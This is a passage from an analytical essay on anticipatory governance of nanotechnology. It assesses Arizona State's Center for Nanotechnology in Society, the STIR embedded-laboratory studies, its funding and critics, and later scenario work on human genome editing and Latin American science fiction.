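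Fisher and colleagues care most about the middle step, and they concede that greater awareness "may not lead to clear instances of things done differently". This makes the theory hard to test, because a laboratory that carries on as before can still count as a success. They also recommend starting from researchers' existing goals and showing how reflection can help achieve them. Scientists are more likely to welcome a visitor who does this, but the visitor can then be accused of complicity.

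### Twenty laboratories

Fisher developed his method during his own 33-month study. The Socio-Technical Integration Research project, or STIR, then tested whether other people could use it in less time and in very different places. Fisher and Guston (2012) report in *STIR* that ten doctoral students from nine universities each joined two laboratories in similar fields, usually in different countries. The last of the twenty studies, in Dalian, China, had begun by December 2011.

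The student first watched how the laboratory made decisions. Then, at regular intervals, the student used a set form of interview to go through a current decision with a researcher, covering the considerations involved and the alternatives. They described the decision together, the student reported observations back to the laboratory, and both could see over the following weeks whether anything changed. The student was not supposed to act as an ethics inspector. The hope was that routine questions would reveal new considerations, which would suggest new alternatives and change some decisions.

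Many researchers began by denying that they made decisions. "We don't really make decisions around here," a laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist working with geneticists. At the end of one exercise, a researcher in the same study said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

The fullest example of the method comes from an associated study outside the core twenty by Bastien Miorin, a master's student in political science. Miorin was working with an environmental engineering laboratory in the United States and asked how it disposed of nanomaterials. One researcher called the conversation "a waste of time" because it slowed the work and had no obvious benefit, and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards, the researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a laboratory meeting to decide whether they were hazardous.

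The group could not settle the question. The researcher and Miorin then developed the argument that such conversations are worth having even when they change nothing immediately, because they expose gaps in policy that only people working in the lab are likely to notice. Miorin's understanding of the precautionary principle also changed. Fisher and Guston do not report where the laboratory disposed of its waste afterward.

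This episode is small but close to what Fisher's theory predicts. The researcher noticed a routine, treated it as a choice and changed it, and the change concerned a risk to people outside the laboratory. Because the researcher was hostile at first, politeness alone is unlikely to explain the change.

Other cases are less persuasive. After Daan Schuurbiers questioned a laboratory's safety habits in a presentation, several people started wearing lab coats again. But one of them had already been thinking about it, and wearing lab coats has little to do with the social direction of a technology. Paul Ellwood, a management student, worked with a researcher who was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. The researcher switched from testing the wet part of the cycle to the dry part, where the particles did stick, and Ellwood noted that the idea had come up during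 an earlier interview. But the wet tests had found nothing, and scientists often try something else after a null result without being prompted.

Conley's first laboratory started a newsletter for patients, a clearer social change. Federica Lucivero, another associate, told a laboratory that it was justifying its work with two contradictory visions, and the director suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the research agenda. Fisher and Guston do not say whether the laboratory did so.

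The centre also tried integration through teaching. In one project, a team joined a laboratory's regular meetings five times in a semester and let the group choose which ethical concerns to discuss. The laboratory's members talked mostly about their treatment of research animals, many of which were primates. This suggests that scientists' worries may differ from those that scholars of nanotechnology bring to the discussion.

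### Whose word is it?

Nearly all the evidence from STIR comes from the people who ran it. The students who asked the questions also judged whether the answers had changed, and most of them needed the material for doctoral research. Fisher designed the protocol, trained the students and visited the sites, and he and Guston reported the results to the agency that had paid for the project. Each student had a baseline from an initial period of observation, but both laboratories in every pair had an embedded researcher, so the study had no laboratory without one for comparison.

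Some testimony comes from the scientists themselves. Three laboratory directors signed a letter to *Nature* with Fisher, and nine laboratory researchers agreed to travel to Washington to present alongside the social scientists. These scientists had agreed to take part and evidently enjoyed it. The most informative account comes from the director of Schuurbiers's second laboratory, who reported a year and a half later that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought a change lasted only if it was connected to what motivated the student's own research.

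Fisher and Guston mostly word their claims carefully, calling the changes "proofs of concept" and some findings "strongly suggestive". This wording seems about right for the claim that an embedded researcher can make scientists more aware of their choices. The evidence that this changes what a laboratory eventually produces is much weaker.

Private companies pose a further difficulty, since they turn much of this research into products. In *Legislating the Laboratory?*, Phelps and Fisher (2011) studied a nanomaterials company to see whether the act's demands for promotion and precaution coexist or compete in daily research. At the 2011 workshop, Celia Merzbacher of the Semiconductor Research Corporation replied to Fisher that, judging from a spot check with colleagues, companies already did much of this informally. Davies records that the participants could not tell how far that was true.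 They also wondered whether a method that places one observer in one laboratory could extend to a whole company, and whether busy firms would let the observers in.

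## Why must the three be done together, and did the combination work?

Barben and colleagues thought foresight, engagement and integration depended on one another, much as a laboratory's microscope is useless without samples and someone trained to run it. They wanted the three to form an "ensemble", a word they took from Edward Hackett, the first-named editor of the handbook in which their chapter appeared. According to Guston, Hackett and colleagues had used it for the people, tools, instruments and techniques that a large research enterprise brings together.

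Guston explains how foresight, engagement and integration depend on one another. Foresight produces futures for the public to evaluate. Producing them takes much the same close collaboration between natural and social scientists as integration does. Social scientists in a laboratory need to bring public values with them, which they learn through engagement.

Guston thinks the experience of CNS-ASU supports this, but the centre's record suggests that the three depend on each other less than he implies. Nobody can debate a brain chip without some description of one, so engagement does need foresight when the technology is remote. But the audience at a science café could discuss a speaker's current research without a scenario. The NanoFutures team needed scientists to check its scenes, and got their help in a few workshops without placing anyone in a laboratory. Bastien Miorin's question about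 waste disposal changed a researcher's habits without the involvement of a citizens' panel.

Each activity can achieve something alone, but none can bring the public's wishes into research by itself. Without engagement, a social scientist in a laboratory can raise only personal concerns or the scientists' own, and a citizens' panel may write a report that no researcher reads if there is no integration. This is a good reason to combine the activities if the aim is to steer technology by public values, but it does not prove that they cannot be built separately. Guston also concluded from this argument that anticipatory governance needs long-term, large-scale funding of the kind his own centre received. He may be right, but he does not compare the combination with cheaper projects that did only one of the three.

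### The human enhancement programme

Guston's main example is the centre's work on human enhancement, in which it applied nearly all its methods to nanotechnology's uses in the brain sciences. Researchers identified specific areas of intense scientific interest. The citizens' forum then discussed the vetted NanoFutures scenes, and its panellists distinguished between products. The centre also formed what Guston calls "enduring partnerships" with scientists and engineers.

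Combining the methods clearly helped here. Some well-informed observers had played down nanotechnology's relevance to this area, and Guston, citing a 2008 volume from the Rathenau Institute in The Hague, thought they were helping to close down discussion. He could answer them with evidence that scientists were already interested. A citizens' panel could not have produced that evidence, but it took more than a survey of scientific papers to learn that people accept a diagnostic implant more readily than artificial eyes.

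Foresight therefore informed engagement, as the theory requires. Evidence that the panels influenced the laboratories is much harder to find. Guston names no research group that changed its plans because of what the 74 panellists thought, and the partnerships he mentions could have formed without the forum.

### Phoenix

The other example comes from city planning in Phoenix, where two of the centre's researchers worked with the planning department through a graduate course called "Anticipatory Governance for Sustainability". The project developed scenarios of how the city might grow, sought residents' views in their neighbourhoods, and brought emerging nanotechnologies into discussions of the long-term plan that state law required. Guston reports that the course was valuable for the students, gave the city help it needed, and gave the centre relationships for later research.

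Phoenix had an official body with a decision to make, which the citizens' forum had lacked. But Guston does not say whether the plan changed as a result, or what nanotechnology contributed to it. A planner deciding where to put housing can use scenarios and neighbourhood meetings without knowing anything about nanotechnology. Guston also does not mention any laboratory whose research the residents could have influenced. The project is better evidence that foresight and engagement suit city planning than that the ensemble can steer nanotechnology.

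The centre nevertheless kept working on cities. For its renewal period, it replaced the human enhancement theme with one on urban design and materials, "Nano and the City". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists some of the activities that followed, including Futurescape City Tours, a Phoenix 2050 Design Studio and a card game called Nano Around the World.

### The test from 2002

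Guston and Sarewitz had proposed a stricter standard: whether events moved from the assessors' scenario, S, towards the versions S′ and S″ that came out of meetings with the public. They planned to follow the participants through interviews, web surveys and diaries. They also wanted to look for wider effects on policy decisions, research and political agendas, and participants' knowledge. When the centre was starting up, Arizona State University similarly promised in *Scientists to assess societal implications of nanotechnology* (2005) that the programme would "assess the influence of these activities on the researchers".

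CNS-ASU had most of what this test required. The scenes could serve as S, and the NanoFutures website invited users to rewrite them, which could have produced S′ and S″. Fisher's laboratory studies followed researchers' decisions over several weeks. But these were separate projects. The forum's panels wrote recommendations instead of new scenarios, and the laboratory studies compared research groups in different countries and were not designed to follow up the scenes. The workshop on the diagnostic device came closest, because the laboratory changed its research focus after working through scenarios, but Guston mentions no lay participants.

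Even a faithful trial would have had problems. It may take decades to learn whether brain chips turn out more like S or S′, so the test suits choices that a laboratory makes within a year or two. The assessors would also have needed to watch similar laboratories that had held no meetings with the public, which Guston and Sarewitz did not propose.

Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues eventually reviewed CNS-ASU in *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering communities* (2019) to judge the merits of its kind of social science. They asked whether such work, besides adding to knowledge, makes scientists and engineers more reflexive and more responsive to society. This differs from the 2002 question. A laboratory can become more reflexive and still build the same device, so even a favourable answer would not show that research had moved from S towards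 S′. The review was also partly a self-assessment, since Fisher and Guston were among its five authors.

### What it cost, and what it lacked

The National Science Foundation had planned to spend about $13 million on a single centre, but instead gave Arizona State $6.2 million and Santa Barbara $5 million for 2005 to 2010. Arizona State's share was about $1.2 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of the proposed 2009 budget for federal nanotechnology research.

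The smaller award narrowed what the ensemble could cover. CNS-ASU dropped two of its four proposed research themes: environmental health and safety, and equity and political economy. Fair access later mattered to five of the six citizens' panels. The centre brought equity back within its first five years, to replace its theme on freedom, privacy and security.

The foundation renewed its support, and CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for Award #0937591* covers a year under the second grant, starting in September 2011. A National Nanotechnology Initiative workshop summary dates the funding of the two centres to 2005–2015. The Santa Barbara centre's term ended after 11 years of activity, according to UC Santa Barbara's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*. Arizona State University had opened a School for the Future of Innovation in Society in 2015, with Guston as founding director, and Selin also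 works there. The researchers therefore had a place to work, but the grant that had paid for doing foresight, engagement and integration together had ended. Guston and Sarewitz had guessed in 2002 that their approach would need decades to win acceptance, as energy efficiency had in industry.

In 2010 Guston listed the planned end of the funding programme among four serious challenges. He thought the three capacities would not stay combined without large, long-term investment, and that no other country had really reached the necessary scale. The methods also needed refining. CNS-ASU's job had been to demonstrate them, and Guston asked who would now run a citizens' forum "with the goal of directly influencing policy".

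Guston also wanted policymakers, scientists and the public to stop expecting predictions from foresight, to value public engagement as communication instead of as a tool, and to treat other disciplines as partners rather than servants. The centre began this change with students. Each year it sponsored three teams in which design, engineering and business students invented nanotechnology products together, and it helped doctoral students in science and engineering add a chapter on social questions to their dissertations. Guston also lists contacts with federal agencies, with officials in Flanders, New Zealand, Australia and Japan, and with more than 50 foreign visitors. These contacts suggest interest in the idea, but he gives no example of a decision they led to.

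The remaining challenge was to find incentives for institutions to change, and political coalitions to support them. Guston was encouraged by the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, after which American universities became much more commercial. But Bayh-Dole offered universities patent income they could spend as they liked, whereas anticipatory governance costs a university money and might lead it to give up a profitable product.

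Regulators were unlikely to supply the missing pressure. In *Settling into the midstream*, Bosso (2016) reviewed nearly 90 papers on the governance of nanotechnology published from 2003 to 2013. In the first of these, scholars hoped that early research on social issues would help avoid the mistakes made with earlier technologies. By about 2010 they were recognising how far past decisions constrained the regulatory system. Bosso found that nanomaterials were reaching the American market under laws and routines designed for chemicals some 40 years earlier, and he expected no fundamental reform without a perceived crisis. Even if a laboratory took the public's concerns seriously, its materials would still be regulated under that system.

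The CHIPS and Science Act, a federal law, has since created another opportunity. In 2023 Guston published an essay on how to make the most of the act's "ethical and societal considerations". He says the act gives the National Science Foundation a mandate in this area.

### The charge of complicity

In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston describes another criticism, that anticipatory governance's closeness to science and technology makes it complicit in their hubris. Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, discuss a similar worry from Brian Wynne, who argued in 2007 that social scientists who get involved in an emerging technology may hide the politics they ought to reveal. For example, a laboratory could point to its resident social scientist as proof that somebody is looking after society's interests, and outsiders might then stop asking who chose the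 research and who will profit from it.

In *Managing the Future Imaginary*, the sociologist Macfarlane observes that scholars of science and technology typically use "anticipatory governance" as shorthand for their own field's role in managing new technologies. In the subtitle, Macfarlane asks whether "post-normal" science, in which facts are uncertain and values disputed, needs public relations.

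Guston answers this charge as he answers his other critics, by saying that anticipatory governance lets excluded people be heard. He and Stilgoe add that exposing the narrow assumptions of experts is "not going far enough" unless scholars also help to build something more democratic. But they accept that "responsible innovation", a later term for similar work, could become a new label for business as usual, and they note that anticipatory governance has often relied on academic scientists and engineers who volunteered. They also discuss the complaint that social scientists were too quick to recommend public dialogue when they could have challenged faulty institutions.

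The citizens' forum is good evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that this work is a public relations exercise to make people more accepting of technology. Participants came out more worried than before, and the organisers published that result. But the panels had no power over policy or research, so the evidence better supports the complaint that this work doesn't change how technology develops.

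### Genome editing and other later uses

In 2013 Stilgoe and colleagues built on the three capacities in a framework for responsible innovation with four parts, anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds research, adopted a version made up of anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. Neither list includes integration as a separate item.

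*Researching the future* (Selin, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) applied the original framework to human genome editing, after the scientist He Jiankui claimed in 2018 to have edited the genes of two embryos that developed into babies. The team interviewed 30 experts in the United States and Western Europe, including biologists, ethicists, lawyers and people from industry. They then made a deck of 52 cards, each describing a force that might shape the technology, and sent it to the participants in a two-day online workshop.

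The participants voted on which forces were the most important and the most uncertain. After some debate they settled on two questions: whether power would be concentrated or spread out, and whether private or public interests would drive the technology. Crossing the two questions produced four possible worlds. For each one, the participants wrote a timeline to 2040 with invented news headlines, and the research team turned their material into a story:

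- In "Wild Frontier", gene editing is widely available under patchy local rules, and buyers have little assurance that it is real or works.
- In "Slow and Steady", democratic oversight and international cooperation bring fair access, and a moratorium covers edits that children would inherit. Rogue actors spread disinformation.
- In "Safety First", catastrophes and a public backlash lead to heavy regulation, and groups of countries set their own priorities.
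- In "Winner Takes All", giant technology companies largely regulate themselves, and only a global elite benefits.

These scenarios include the politics that the NanoFutures team had left for readers to supply. That makes them more useful for discussing who should control a technology, but it also means experts had chosen the main social questions before the public saw them. "Slow and Steady" is so plainly the most attractive scenario that the set nearly sorts futures into good and bad, which Selin had worried about in the earlier project. Selin and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on whom they invite, that many people cannot spare several days, and that choosing experts can reinforce existing inequalities. They add that experts find it hard to speculate about what they cannot know.

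Foresight carried over very well to genome editing, where the team used a more elaborate method than before. Engagement carried over too, since the team went on to use the scenarios in public deliberations about values. *Governing with Public Engagement*, which Guston and Selin wrote with others in 2024, presents an anticipatory approach to the same technology. Integration had a smaller role. Biologists gave interviews and experts from several fields met in the workshop, but the study did not place social scientists in laboratories, and its scenarios are more about who governs genome editing than about what a research group should do next. Selin and colleagues now describe the approach as a set of methods to foster "foresight, reflection, and flexibility".

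In *Beyond Star Trek*, a recent application even further from the laboratory, Londoño-Proaño (2026) cites the three capacities and argues that Latin American science fiction is itself a form of anticipatory governance. One of the three works studied is Londoño-Proaño's own novel, *The Unproductive*, in which a corporate order clones people, ranks them by their genes and eliminates those it considers useless. In Daniel Salvo's story *Quipucamayoc*, a keeper of the Inca empire's knotted-cord records inserts a false sequence and sets off an information crisis. Santiago Páez's *El Yachak* is about an Andean healer who treats the crew of an alien ship. Londoño-Proaño argues that such fiction raises questions about who will count as genetically deficient and whose knowledge will disappear, because it comes from places where people have already suffered both.

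This is a useful addition to foresight. The NanoFutures team also drew on science fiction, and an engineer checking whether a device could work would not raise questions like these. Londoño-Proaño accepts that anticipatory governance does not require certain predictions, but lists its first capacity as "forecasting", which Barben and colleagues distrusted. The study also did not examine how readers respond to the stories or whether the stories affect policy, so it cannot show that the fiction leads anyone to deliberate.
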